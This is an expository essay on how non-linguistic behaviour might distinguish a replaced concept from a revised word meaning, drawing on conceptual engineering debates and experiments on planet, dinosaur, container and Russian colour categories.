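# Telling a replaced concept from a revised word meaning by non-linguistic behaviour

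## Concepts, word meanings and what a revision can change

A concept is what an agent uses to classify things, form expectations about them and draw inferences. A word meaning is what a word stands for or expresses, in a language or for a single speaker. The two often change together, but they need not. A person who starts using a word differently may have acquired a new concept, or she may have attached the word to something else and gone on thinking as before. What she says is poor evidence of which happened. Non-linguistic behaviour may provide further evidence, and for animals and very young children it is the only evidence available.

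In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto because, as Landes and Reuter (2025) explain in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Pluto has not cleared its orbit of debris. Suppose a speaker who learned at school that there are nine planets reads about the decision and now says there are eight. On the word hypothesis, "planet" now expresses something else for her, perhaps only "whatever astronomers have on their list", but she still thinks with the old concept. She would still group Pluto with Neptune and Mars when picturing the solar system or guessing what an unfamiliar body is like. On the concept hypothesis, a different concept has replaced the old one, and it groups bodies partly by whether they have cleared their orbits. She would then exclude Pluto from the group in her thinking as well as in her speech.

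Her use of the word fits both hypotheses, since either way she will say that Pluto is not a planet and correct a friend who counts nine planets. Asking her for a definition does not help much, because she can repeat the astronomers' definition whether or not she thinks with it. Asking whether Pluto is the same kind of thing as Neptune does not help either, because she may have adjusted her use of "kind of thing" to match, or may give the answer she expects an informed person to give. A long interview might turn up slips or odd inferences, which would be some evidence. But each new answer is also word use, and a defender of the word hypothesis can usually explain it in the same way as the first.

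*Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023) describes a distinction by the philosopher Jennifer Nado that shows how one person could classify things differently in speech and in thought. Nado writes that people may follow classification procedures, which are something like recipes for sorting things, either automatically or on purpose. Someone who has learned that birds are dinosaurs can classify a sparrow as a dinosaur on purpose, although she would not think to do so when a sparrow lands on the windowsill. The Pluto speaker may likewise apply the astronomers' rule when she talks and an older rule the rest of the time. Landes and Reuter also cite evidence from developmental psychology that everyday concepts do not turn into scientific ones, which seem to suppress them instead. If that holds for "planet", the speaker could have both concepts at once.

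### Word use and sorting without words

A non-linguistic test uses instructions, materials and responses that do not depend on the subject's understanding of words. For the Pluto case, an experimenter might lay out unlabelled diagrams of bodies on their orbits, some orbits clear and others full of debris. The experimenter puts the diagrams of Mars and Neptune in one tray and that of a comet in another, then leaves the speaker to sort the rest. Her word use and her sorting may each have changed or stayed the same, which gives four possible combinations.

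| Use of the word | Sorting without words | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | The word has a new meaning for the speaker, and she thinks with the old concept |
| Changed | Changed | Her concept has changed along with the word, or she has new beliefs about the same things |
| Unchanged | Changed | She thinks differently and keeps the old label, out of habit or to be understood |
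| Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing has changed, or the change is one that neither measure picks up |

None of these readings is safe without further checks. If the speaker says that Pluto is not a planet but still puts it in the tray with Neptune, this supports the hypothesis that she revised only the word's meaning, but she may have sorted by roundness because the diagrams made it conspicuous. The result is stronger evidence if astronomers given the same diagrams sort Pluto apart from Neptune. The opposite error is also possible, since an adult can silently name the pictures and sort by those names even when the procedure uses no words. Perhaps the least familiar combination is the old word with the new sorting, as when an amateur astronomer treats Pluto like any other icy body in planning her observations but still calls it a planet out of affection.

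When a speaker's speech and non-linguistic behaviour have both changed, a third hypothesis is possible. She may have kept the same concept and still mean the same by "planet", and have changed only her beliefs. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, and Sawyer retells it in *Truth and Objectivity in Conceptual Engineering*. A man named Alf believes that the arthritis in his knee has spread to his thigh, and his doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in joints. Sawyer argues that their disagreement about arthritis is genuine because both have the concept arthritis. They differ in their conceptions, the sets of beliefs that each associates with the concept. If Alf accepts the correction, he will stop applying the word to his thigh, and he may also stop treating his thigh as he treats his knee. His speech and non-linguistic behaviour will then both have changed,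 although on Sawyer's account his concept will not have.

Transfer, the spread of what someone has learned on some items to items on which she had no training, offers a partial check on the belief hypothesis. If the Pluto speaker has learned only a fact about Pluto, she should sort other bodies as she always did. If she now sorts by a new rule, she should put an unfamiliar round body on a crowded orbit wherever she puts Pluto. Transfer can therefore distinguish a belief about one thing from a general change in how she groups things, but it can't distinguish a new concept from a new general belief, such as the belief that planets clear their orbits, because both predict the same sorting. In Sawyer's view, a person can have the concept cat while believing that cats are robots, and no belief is so central that giving it up means losing the concept. Anyone who agrees can describe even a thorough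 change in sorting as a change of belief.

### Agents without words

A pigeon has no word to reattach, so the word hypothesis does not apply to it, but a similar one does. Suppose an experimenter rewards a pigeon for pecking at pictures from one set but not from another, and then switches which set brings the reward, a change psychologists call a reversal. The bird comes to peck at pictures that it used to leave alone. It may still group the pictures exactly as before and have switched only its response to each group, much as a speaker can move a label from one class of things to another. The belief hypothesis has a counterpart close to this one. The bird may have learned that the other pictures now bring food, which would also leave its grouping unchanged.

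The bird's behaviour would be evidence that one concept had replaced another only if the bird now distinguished some pictures it used to treat alike, treated alike some it used to distinguish, and carried the new grouping over to pictures and responses that were not part of the training. Even then, the bird might have kept the old grouping without using it, as the Pluto speaker might.

Whether a pigeon's class counts as a concept depends on the standard, which varies considerably between fields. According to Shea's encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (2024), researchers on animals often want to know only whether behaviour generalises at the level of a category, or whether an animal can learn an abstract relation such as same and different. Some also require processing that goes beyond perception. Philosophers and psychologists who work on human thought tend to require more. Many accept the philosopher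 Gareth Evans's generality constraint, under which concepts must recombine freely, so someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji. Sorting pictures into two groups falls far short of showing this ability. A result with pigeons may therefore establish a change of concept by the first standard but not by Evans's.

The question about animals also matters for people. If a creature without language can replace one concept with another, then concept change is not merely change in word meaning, because the creature has no words. Failing to find such a creature would not show that human concepts change only when word meanings do, since the animals tested might lack concepts or the tests might be too crude. Parthemore, in *Conceptual change and development on multiple time scales*, takes the position that concepts are separable from language, and proposes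 to discuss them at the level of the individual, the community and the society as well as that of language. A case of concept change without words would fairly directly support discussing concepts at the level of the individual.

### What changes in a revision

Most of the developed answers to this question come from work on conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and improving concepts or word meanings. A revision changes some features of a concept or meaning that remains the same one, whereas a replacement substitutes a numerically different concept. A common objection is that revision in this sense never happens, and that every attempt to re-engineer a concept only moves attention from one concept to another. *What Topic Continuity Problem?* (2022) sets out this objection and replies that people can replace a concept and still address the same topic.

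The philosopher Herman Cappelen's account of conceptual engineering does not rely on concepts. In his book *Fixing Language* (2018), as Koch and colleagues summarise it, conceptual engineers try to change the intensions of words. A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is a function that gives its extension in each possible world. Cappelen prefers intensions because theories of concepts are contentious and he thinks he can explain the same phenomena without one. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, he adds that people can keep discussing the same topic after the intension of their word has changed. He attributes this continuity to causal connections between earlier and later uses, and in part to what speakers and interpreters treat as the same topic.

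On this account, what "planet" denotes may have changed since 2006 while the topic stayed the same. The trays of diagrams are irrelevant to this, and the individual speaker largely is too. Cappelen holds that intensions depend on experts, a word's history and vast patterns of use, none of which one person controls. A word hypothesis about a single speaker therefore has to concern what she intends to convey by "planet", which may differ from what the word means in English. The philosopher Edouard Machery objects, in the summary by Koch and colleagues, that Cappelen takes an unnecessary detour through semantics. Machery argues that conceptual engineers care about how well people categorise and infer, and that there is no agreement on how intensions bear on that. If Machery is right, a sorting task is closer to what conceptual engineers care about than any fact about a word's intension.

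Sawyer (2020), in *The Role of Concepts in Fixing Language*, argues against Cappelen that we need concepts to explain the continuity of a topic. *The Importance of Concepts* (Sawyer 2018) distinguishes concepts from word meanings. On this theory, a word's meaning at a given time is the description of its subject matter that speakers would agree on if they discussed it using the knowledge then available, and the word's extension is whatever fits that description. A concept depends instead on real relations between thinkers and properties in the world, regardless of what anyone believes about those properties.

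In both of Sawyer's main examples a word's meaning changes, but only in the first does the word come to express a different concept. "Meat" once meant food in general and now means animal flesh that people eat, so both its concept and its subject matter have changed. Nobody had to lose the concept of food in the process, which makes "meat" a good model for the word hypothesis. "Whale" once meant, roughly, a very large fish with a blowhole, and now means a marine mammal with one. Sawyer accepts the odd consequence that the older word may have had nothing in its extension. But people then and now stood in relation to the same animals, so they share a concept and really disagree when one group calls whales fish. The belief hypothesis therefore fits an individual who learns that whales are mammals, although the word's public meaning changes too.

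It is not obvious whether "planet" resembles "meat" or "whale". Sawyer defers the question of when a community has described the same thing better and when it has begun describing a different, perhaps related, part of the world. On her account, behaviour is unlikely to settle the case of "planet", because the answer depends on which property, if any, earlier speakers were related to when they talked of planets.

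Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, thinks a concept can survive a change in what it covers. She takes a concept's content to be a division of possible things into those that fall under it and those that do not. Suppose biologists discover that a supposed breed of dog belongs to another species, and people stop counting it among the dogs. If concepts have their content essentially, these people have a new concept, and keeping the word "dog" hides the replacement. Haslanger denies that concepts must have their content essentially. Her counterexample is the metre, whose standard scientists have fixed at least six times since 1798, in some cases changing its length very slightly. The concept's content shifted each time, but it seems natural to say that people kept improving one concept, since it went on doing the same job. She does not insist on that description, and she offers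 no rule for deciding such cases, which she regards as matters of judgement that depend on one's questions and purposes. Cappelen rejects the appeal to function because a reformer may want to change the function too.

If Haslanger is right, a non-linguistic test can answer only part of the question. It can show that a speaker used to group Pluto with Neptune and no longer does. Without an account of what makes a concept the same one over time, more sorting data will not show whether she has revised one concept or replaced it with another.

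Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, is less concerned with identity over time. He defines conceptual engineering as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts, which includes building new concepts as well as fixing old ones. He also distinguishes same-word engineering, which gives an old expression a new meaning, from different-word engineering, which uses a different expression. The astronomers did same-word engineering when they redefined "planet". If they had instead coined a term for bodies that clear their orbits, the Pluto speaker could have learned it and kept "planet" for the nine, and nobody would have been tempted to think that she had lost a concept. Chalmers often favours keeping both the old concept and the new one, for different purposes.

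Reformers still have good reason to want the old word, because "marriage" has associations and legal roles that "civil union" lacks. Chalmers thinks that a change in use is enough for many practical purposes, so if everyone applies "marriage" to same-sex couples, it matters little whether a historical link still ties the word to its older meaning. That seems right for social reform, but it doesn't help us tell a new concept from a new label, since both hypotheses explain the changed use.

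### Three theories of concepts and what they imply for a test

How much a sorting task can reveal depends on what a concept is. Haslanger treats concepts as abilities, so that having the concept dog means having a cluster of capacities for attention, categorisation, memory, inference and feeling that a person uses to handle information about dogs and coordinate with other people. On this theory, behaviour displays the concept fairly directly. But abilities vary and come in degrees. Haslanger holds that a vet and a dog owner share the concept dog, though the vet can answer many more questions about dogs. A tester who finds a difference in some ability therefore has to decide whether it amounts to a different concept or a finer grasp of the same one. A single sorting task also tests only a few of these capacities.

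Many psychologists think of a concept as a stored body of information. Shea lists the main candidates: definitions, prototypes (the properties that members of a category typically have), exemplars (remembered instances) and small theories about what causes what. Children, for example, reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk even if it comes to look and behave like a cat, so they must be using something besides appearance. Machery and the philosopher Manuel Gustavo Isaac limit this information to what a person retrieves by default, quickly and in any context. On their view, the Pluto speaker gains a belief when she reads that planets clear their orbits, but the belief hypothesis applies only until that information comes to mind by default, at which point her concept has changed. A test should therefore be fast and avoid reminding her of the astronomers' decision.

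People draw on prototypes, exemplars and theories on different occasions, even for the same subject matter. The speaker might group Pluto with Neptune by appearance in one task and separate them by orbit in the next, with no change of any kind in between. Shea concludes that it is better to reserve "concept" for the mental representation that gives access to all this information, and to call the information itself a conception.

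Externalists hold that a thinker's concepts depend partly on her environment or community. In Hilary Putnam's classic thought experiment, the liquid in the rivers and drinking glasses of a distant planet is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. A person there could be internally identical to a person on Earth. On the externalist view, the person on Earth thinks about water and the other thinks about XYZ, so they have different concepts, although they would drink, pour and sort in the same way in any test an experimenter could give them. Conversely, Alf and his doctor behave differently but share a concept. An externalist will therefore want to know more than how a subject behaves.

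For a speaker, the further facts may include the experts she defers to. An animal's history can supply some of these facts. On one leading externalist theory, as Shea describes it, a concept refers to the things that made a pattern of behaviour succeed, so that learning or natural selection kept the pattern going. An experimenter who has trained a pigeon since it hatched knows much of that history and has some control over it. Externalism therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to test for animal concepts.

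A milder version of the difficulty arises with coextensive concepts, which are different concepts that apply to exactly the same things. The stock example in philosophy is a stargazer who has one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star and does not realise that both are Venus. Sorting objects could not separate the two concepts, because both apply only to Venus. Other behaviour might, since someone who had only the concept of the morning star would get up before dawn to look for it but would have no reason to go outside at dusk.

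## Planet and dinosaur: testing adults after a revision

In December 2022, Landes and Reuter ran an experiment on adults much like the imaginary Pluto speaker. They tried to change some people's concept of a planet to match the astronomers', which excludes Pluto, and other people's concept of a dinosaur to match the palaeontologists', which includes birds. Hours or days later, they tested these people without telling them that the test was related to what they had read. Landes and Reuter treat a concept as information in one person's mind and use "revision" to mean a change in that information.

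The researchers chose these two cases because experts have already made both changes and many other people have not. They also thought it would be unethical to spread concepts that did not serve the participants' own interest in knowing things. Based on the participants who read nothing beforehand, they estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of British and American users of Prolific, the survey site where they recruited, still had the everyday concept of a planet, and that 70 to 100 per cent still had the everyday concept of a dinosaur.

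### A delayed and disguised test

Someone who reads that Pluto is not a planet and answers a question about it a minute later may only be repeating what is still in working memory. Landes and Reuter wanted to know what people retained, so they opened the second session two hours after the first and left it open for about three days. The median gap between sessions was 5.1 hours and the mean was 13.0.

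Landes and Reuter disguised the second survey to deal with two further problems. People who can see which answer an experimenter hopes for tend to give it. A subtler problem is that someone who has just read about Pluto will take a question about Pluto as part of the same conversation, while a person in the control group reads it without that context. The two groups would then differ partly because they understood the question differently. Landes and Reuter therefore posted the second survey from another account, changed its appearance, and placed the key question fourth of five, among questions about things such as chairs or Taylor Swift.

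Each concept had a short text of about 200 words and a longer version with pictures that took two to three minutes to read. The short text on planets quoted NASA's version of the astronomers' definition and a BBC explanation of Pluto's status. The short text on dinosaurs quoted a popular science article and compared birds to bats, which are mammals that happen to fly. The longer version on planets explained that two kinds of round body orbit the sun, and showed Pluto's messy orbit beside the orbits of the eight planets. The longer version on dinosaurs showed birdlike prehistoric animals alongside emus and shoebills.

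Of the 1,091 people recruited, 361 were controls who read nothing and 730 read one of the four versions. Of the readers, 560 returned for the second session, and Landes and Reuter removed 12 who had guessed its purpose, leaving 548. Each person answered only one kind of test question about one concept, and nobody answered it both before and after reading, so the data show a difference between groups and not a change in any individual. The remaining readers and the controls were similar in age and sex ratio, but the readers may have been somewhat more diligent, because a quarter of the original readers had dropped out of the analysis and the controls had only one session to complete.

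### Three measures

In the completion task, people finished the sentence "Dinosaurs are ..." or "Pluto is ..." to make it true. In the feature-listing task, they gave three characteristics that came to mind for dinosaurs or Pluto. In the categorisation task, they saw four items and marked which were dinosaurs or which were planets. The test item was a seagull for dinosaurs and Pluto for planets.

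Landes and Reuter counted the answers that conflicted with expert opinion, such as "extinct" for dinosaurs or "a planet" for Pluto. They did not count answers that took no position, including "ugly animals", "cold" and several about the Disney dog. The table gives the chi-squared statistic for each comparison with the controls, which is larger when the proportions in the two groups differ more than expected by chance. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the reading had no effect.

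| Measure | Planet, both versions | Planet, text | Planet, pictures | Dinosaur, both versions | Dinosaur, text | Dinosaur, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 8.67 (0.003) | 2.93 (0.087) | 10.14 (0.001) | 2.88 (0.089) | 2.59 (0.11) | 1.70 (0.19) |
| Feature listing | 8.05 (0.005) | 3.41 (0.064) | 9.98 (0.002) | 0.77 (0.38) | 1.27 (0.26) | 0.11 (0.74) |
| Categorisation | 33.48 (<0.001) | 31.47 (<0.001) | 14.97 (<0.001) | 36.61 (<0.001) | 35.63 (<0.001) | 28.89 (<0.001) |

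People's categorisations moved closer to the experts' for both concepts, whichever version they had read. On the other two measures, readers of the planet material gave around 20 percentage points fewer answers that conflicted with expert opinion than the controls did. Readers of the dinosaur material did not differ significantly from the controls on either measure. This does not show that the dinosaur material had no effect, because each version and measure had only about 45 readers on average, and the study could easily have missed a small effect.

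With planet, only the longer version, which included pictures, produced significant shifts on the two open-ended measures. When Landes and Reuter compared the two versions directly, however, they found no significant difference on any measure, and they suggest only that visual aids may have helped.

Some of the difference between planet and dinosaur may come from the prompts. The open-ended prompts for planet were about Pluto, a single disputed case, while those for dinosaur were about dinosaurs in general. A person who had learned one fact about Pluto could change her answer without thinking differently about any other body. Someone who fully accepts that birds are dinosaurs might still write "extinct" because the word "dinosaurs" makes her think of *Tyrannosaurus*. A dinosaur prompt equivalent to the Pluto one would have been "A seagull is ...", and nobody knows how readers would have completed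 it.

### Why planet may have been easier

Landes and Reuter considered three explanations. Pluto resembles a typical planet more than a bird resembles a typical dinosaur, which might make people more willing to accept a change involving Pluto. People might also find it easier to shrink a category, as children do when they learn that not every boy is a brother, than to expand one. Or they might already have heard about Pluto's reclassification, so a few minutes' reading completed a change already under way.

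In November 2024, 180 new people answered some of these questions, each about only one of the concepts. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated an eagle's similarity to a typical dinosaur at −1.17 on average, and Pluto's similarity to a typical planet at 0.45. The difference was large (t(175) = 6.64, p < 0.001, d = 1.0, where d expresses the gap in standard deviations). Of those asked about Pluto, 49 per cent agreed with the experts that it is "technically" not a planet, but only 16 per cent of those asked about eagles agreed that they are "technically" dinosaurs.

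This fits the prior-exposure explanation fairly well. It supports the similarity explanation less clearly because, as Landes and Reuter point out, a close resemblance to typical planets should make Pluto harder to exclude. The average ratings for Pluto and eagles did not differ significantly in their distance from the scale's midpoint (p = 0.095), so the follow-up did not establish whether shrinking a category is easier than expanding it.

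The similarity ratings also varied with whether people accepted the experts' classification. Those who agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet rated its similarity to a typical planet at −0.17, against 1.41 among those who disagreed. For eagles and dinosaurs, the ratings were 0.21 among those who accepted the classification and −1.64 among those who did not. People who accept the experts' classification may therefore see different resemblances. But the follow-up did not teach participants anything, and people who already thought Pluto an odd planet may have been more ready to believe the astronomers.

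### Beliefs, two senses or a new concept

Landes and Reuter raise the belief hypothesis as an objection to their own study. Participants may only have learned that Pluto is not a planet and that birds are dinosaurs, without changing their concepts. The reply draws on Machery's view, shared by Eugen Fischer, that a concept includes only what comes to mind by default. A person may know that France's longest border is with Brazil, because of French Guiana, but think of Paris or the flag when she reads the word "France". On this account, the flag is part of her concept of France, while the Brazilian border is only something she believes. Participants who answer an open-ended prompt in an unrelated survey, hours after the reading, should therefore give mostly information that belongs to their concepts.

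They concede that the categorisation task may have tested scientific knowledge instead, since categorisation changed so readily for both concepts. They defend the other two measures, arguing that the features people list are not obviously propositions, and so not obviously beliefs. And because completion and feature listing rose and fell together, the two probably have a common cause.

The reply is only partly convincing. A person who writes "not a planet" has stated a proposition, even if "cold" and "far away" are less clearly propositions. A fact read five hours ago may also come to mind easily because it is recent. Landes and Reuter found no sign that the length of the gap mattered, but they acknowledge that genuine uptake would last for years. The reply also depends on Machery and Fischer's line between concept and belief, so Sawyer could accept every result and still describe the change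 as one of belief.

Landes and Reuter also leave open the possibility that participants kept the everyday sense of "planet" or "dinosaur" and added a technical one. Many people would then have acquired a new concept without anyone replacing an old one. The word "fruit" has two senses of this kind, since a tomato is a fruit in botany but not in cooking. Someone who understands both statements has a culinary concept and a botanical one, and uses the same word for both.

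The belief reading fits the split between the measures fairly easily. People can report a fact they have learned when a question calls for it, which explains the shift in categorisation. Whether the fact comes to mind unprompted depends on how familiar it is, and Pluto's demotion is far better known than the ancestry of birds. The two-senses reading fits if a question about which items are dinosaurs prompts people to use the technical sense, while "Dinosaurs are ..." prompts the everyday one. It explains planet only if the technical sense was already familiar enough to come to mind in both settings. A thorough change of concept accounts well for planet, where all three measures moved, but for dinosaur it still needs an explanation of why "extinct" remained such a natural answer.

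The word hypothesis also fits. A participant who learned what experts now call a planet or a dinosaur, but went on thinking as before, could still have answered every question as the readers did. Landes and Reuter come close to saying this when they discuss externalist theories of meaning. They expect externalists to say that the experiment spread true beliefs about what "planet" already meant, without changing its meaning.

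### Older ideas beneath learned ones

If people add scientific concepts without losing everyday ones, the everyday concepts should sometimes interfere with the scientific ones. The psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel looked for such interference in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). According to Scientific American, they asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements true or false. Some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", have the same truth value in science and in the theories children form without being taught. Others have different truth values, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is true in science but false in the children's theories. In a passage quoted by Occidental College, where he works, Shtulman concluded that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial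 intuitions".

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, had already reported the same kind of test with 65 students. In all ten subjects, from fractions to evolution, the students made more mistakes when science and intuition disagreed. In astronomy, they judged 83 per cent of statements correctly when the two agreed but only 66 per cent when they disagreed. Disagreement also slowed their answers in every subject, significantly so in eight. In astronomy, they took 3,700 milliseconds instead of 3,457. In those eight subjects, the delay remained significant for correct answers alone, so it was not simply due to guessing by students who had never learned the science.

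*Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) reports that others have since found this pattern in subjects including chemistry, geometry and algebra. It also cites work showing the pattern among science professors, who are faster and more accurate than other people but still slow down when science and intuition conflict. *What happens to naive ideas in an experts’ mind?* describes brain imaging relevant to people with doctorates, in which frontal areas involved in inhibiting irrelevant thoughts were more active for naive ideas than for matched control ideas. This is consistent with suppression, but the same areas also support other demanding kinds of thinking.

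Shtulman and Young's second experiment comes closest to what Landes and Reuter did. They gave 138 students a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter, and had them judge statements on both topics before and after it. The lesson on matter included examples that nobody can see or feel, such as vapours. On the topic of the lesson, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The gap in speed also shrank, but by no more than on the topic the students had not studied, so Shtulman and Young attribute that change to practice. In their first experiment, 66 of the 100 students saw pictures between the statements. Scientific diagrams made the answers more accurate but no faster overall. A short lesson can therefore change which answer people settle on while the older answer still interferes. The same may have been true of readers of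 the dinosaur material, who classified a seagull correctly but still thought of dinosaurs as extinct.

The delay might, however, reflect how often words occur together. "Tiger" and "alive" occur together more often than "mushroom" and "alive", and that alone could make the sentence about tigers quicker to judge. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested this with 134 students. They measured how often the words in each statement occur together, and separately collected ratings of whether its subject has the attributes that matter to an intuitive theory. Both measures predicted speed and accuracy, but the ratings explained three to five times more of the variation. This makes a purely verbal explanation unlikely, although the evidence is still judgements about sentences.

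It is also uncertain how far these findings extend to Pluto. Children watch the sky and conclude that the sun moves before anyone teaches them astronomy. But people learned the list of nine planets at school, and learned about extinct dinosaurs from books and museums, so the older concepts in Landes and Reuter's study may be less entrenched. *From Knowledge to Intuition* (Schoenmakers and De Neys, 2026) outlines a project on when scientific concepts themselves become intuitive, including the effect of the age at which people acquire them.

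### A version without words

None of Landes and Reuter's measures can distinguish a replaced concept from a revised word meaning. People answered two of them in words, and a revised word meaning can explain those answers. The categorisation task included pictures, but people had to say which ones showed planets or dinosaurs, so someone who had only learned what the word now covers would choose correctly.

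Some existing tasks rely much less on category names. Shtulman and Young describe experiments in which adults judge which of two balls is more likely to float. They answer quickly when a wooden ball and a lead ball are the same size, but more slowly when the wooden ball is large and the lead one is small, apparently because they still expect big things to sink. *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?*, a blog post from Cognition and Culture, describes people who watched moving objects vanish and then had to recall where they had last seen them. They tended to place the objects too far along a path that fits an older physics, in which a moving thing carries its own impetus, better than Newton's. In both cases, people's choices or expectations reveal how they think without requiring them to classify anything by name.

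The following design is an illustration, not a report of an experiment. Four groups would read different texts. The first would get Landes and Reuter's explanation, and the second only the news that astronomers no longer call Pluto a planet, with no reason given. The third would read about clear and crowded orbits without meeting the word "planet" or the name "Pluto", and the fourth about something unrelated. All four would do three tasks with unlabelled drawings before the reading and again some days later, in a survey that looked unconnected:

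- **Grouping.** Each trial shows an invented round body on a clear orbit, a smaller round one on a crowded orbit and an irregular lump on a crowded orbit. The participant drags together the two that belong together.
- **Choice.** Panels showing Mars or Neptune hide a coin and panels showing comets do not. Once participants have learned this, they decide whether to pay to open a panel showing a small round body on a crowded orbit.
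- **Expectation.** A light comes on at the left after Mars or Neptune and at the right after a comet, and the participant presses a key on the same side. After a small round body on a crowded orbit the light is equally likely to appear on either side. Faster presses on the left would suggest that she expected it to go with the planets.

| Hypothesis | Picture of Pluto, if recognised | Invented round bodies on crowded orbits | Under time pressure |
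|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word's meaning changed | Stays with the planets | Stay with the planets | No unusual delay |
| She learned one fact about Pluto | May move | Stay with the planets | No unusual delay |
| She has an old and a new concept | Depends on the setting | Depend on the setting | Slower, with lapses into the old grouping |
| A new concept has taken over | Moves away from the planets | Move away from the planets | As fast as for other bodies |

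The second and third groups would help interpret these results. If people who learned only the new label sorted as before, but people who read the full explanation sorted differently, the label alone could not explain the change. If people who read only about orbits began to separate the small round bodies from the planets but still called Pluto a planet, their thinking would have changed even though their use of the word had not. A dinosaur version could use *Triceratops* and *Tyrannosaurus* in place of Mars and Neptune, lizards in place of comets, and a gull as the test case.

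The design still could not tell a new concept from a new general belief about orbits. An unchanged grouping would also not prove that only the word had changed, because Mars and Neptune are both round and the practice trials might teach people to attend to shape. Time pressure would make it harder for adults to name the drawings silently, but would not stop them.

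## Containers and shades of blue: when naming and sorting disagree

Languages often divide the same things differently, so psychologists can compare word meanings with concepts without changing anyone's vocabulary. They ask speakers of several languages to name the same objects and sort them into groups. If people who name the objects differently also sort them differently, word meanings and concepts may vary together. Psychologists call it a dissociation when the names differ but the sorting does not.

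### Household containers in three languages

In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman, Gennari and colleagues (1999) showed photographs of 60 common containers, such as bottles and jars, to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish or Mandarin Chinese. Participants both named the containers and sorted them into piles by physical, functional or overall similarity, as instructed.

The three groups named the containers quite differently. Mandarin speakers gave a single name to most of them, including many that English speakers split between "jar" and "bottle". Spanish speakers used more names than the other two groups. The groups differed much less in how they sorted the containers into piles. Two containers that share a name in one language but not in another seemed about equally alike to speakers of both.

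The word hypothesis predicts a similar pattern for the Pluto speaker, whose words would change while her thinking stayed the same. Malt and colleagues did not observe such a change, because they compared different people rather than the same people before and after. Still, if people can name things very differently and sort them so similarly, a difference in naming is weak evidence of a difference in concepts.

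Sorting by similarity may be too coarse to reveal the concepts behind the names. Sixty objects make 1,770 pairs, most of them easy to tell apart. Speakers of any language will probably separate a cardboard juice box from a glass jar. Hundreds of such pairs could produce close overall agreement even if the groups disagreed about the few containers on the border between a bottle and a jar, where a difference in concepts would matter. Similarity is also not the same as category membership, as children's judgements about skunks suggest, and an English speaker's concept of a bottle might include some, but not all, of the objects in several of her piles. The containers therefore show that people can agree about similarity while using different names, but not that they have all the same concepts.

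Another weakness of sorting is that people may use words to choose their answer, even when they don't have to give it verbally. In some experiments, people saw three colour chips and chose the two that went together, and they often chose the two with the same name in their language. In a passage quoted in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007), the psychologist Steven Pinker illustrates the problem by imagining a participant who cannot tell what the experimenter wants, so she pairs two chips because she would call both green.

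Silent naming of this kind makes sorting follow language. It is therefore unlikely to explain why speakers sorted the containers alike, because their different names should have led them to make different piles. It is a much more serious problem when sorting and naming match, as they would for a Pluto speaker who changed both.

### Two Russian blues

Winawer and colleagues wanted a task with a correct answer, so that participants would have no reason to fall back on names. Russian has no single ordinary word for blue, so speakers have to choose between "goluboy" for lighter blues and "siniy" for darker ones. The researchers made 20 shades running from light to dark and showed them in threes, with one square above two others. Participants pressed a key to show which of the lower squares was identical to the upper one. The squares stayed in view until participants answered, so they did not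 have to remember any colours.

The wrong answer was in the same Russian category as the right one on some trials and in the other category on the rest. If the Russian words affect discrimination, Russian speakers should respond faster when the two shades are in different categories, but English speakers should not. People draw the boundary between the categories in slightly different places, so each participant classified the shades at the end of the session, and the researchers analysed the responses relative to that participant's own boundary.

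Participants did the task under three conditions, one of which had no second task. In the verbal condition they silently rehearsed an eight-digit number through eight colour trials, then picked it out from a version with one digit changed. In the spatial condition they remembered which four squares of a four-by-four grid were black. In a separate test, the two memory tasks had been about equally difficult, with 96 per cent correct for the numbers and 95 per cent for the grids.

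The final analysis covered 21 speakers of each language. The table gives mean reaction times in milliseconds for the harder comparisons, in which the wrong answer was only two shades away from the right one. The advantage is the time saved when the two shades fell on opposite sides of the boundary. Rounding explains the discrepancies of one millisecond.

| Second task | Russian, across boundary | Russian, same side | Russian advantage | English, across boundary | English, same side | English advantage |
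|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 124 | 900 | 914 | 14 |
| Spatial | 1,162 | 1,270 | 109 | 911 | 922 | 11 |
| Verbal | 1,325 | 1,260 | −64 | 952 | 955 | 3 |

Russian speakers were significantly faster across the boundary with no second task (p = 0.018) and with the spatial task (p = 0.041). With the verbal task they were slower across the boundary, but not significantly (p = 0.076). English speakers had no significant advantage across the boundary in any condition. The boundary also made no difference to the Russian speakers when the wrong answer was four shades away.

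The verbal task helps to distinguish two ways Russian could have this effect. A lifetime of choosing between two words might have permanently sharpened the speakers' vision near the boundary. If so, rehearsing digits might slow their responses in general, but they should still do better across the boundary than within a category. If the advantage instead disappears while they rehearse digits, they were probably using the words during the task. Winawer and colleagues draw this conclusion, although they can't say whether the words influenced early vision or only a later stage of the decision.

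When asked to divide the shades into light and dark, English speakers put the boundary in almost exactly the same place as Russian speakers, so the result does not mean that English speakers lack the concept of light blue. Winawer and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from habit, because Russian speakers have to draw the distinction in ordinary speech.

With no second task, Russian speakers answered the harder comparisons correctly 93 per cent of the time within a category but only 87 per cent of the time across the boundary. This weakens the study's evidence, because they may have been trading accuracy for speed. Winawer and colleagues reply that the difference in accuracy varied little between the spatial and verbal conditions, whereas the difference in speed varied greatly. Their reply defends the effect of the verbal task better than it defends the original speed advantage.

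### Retests and failures

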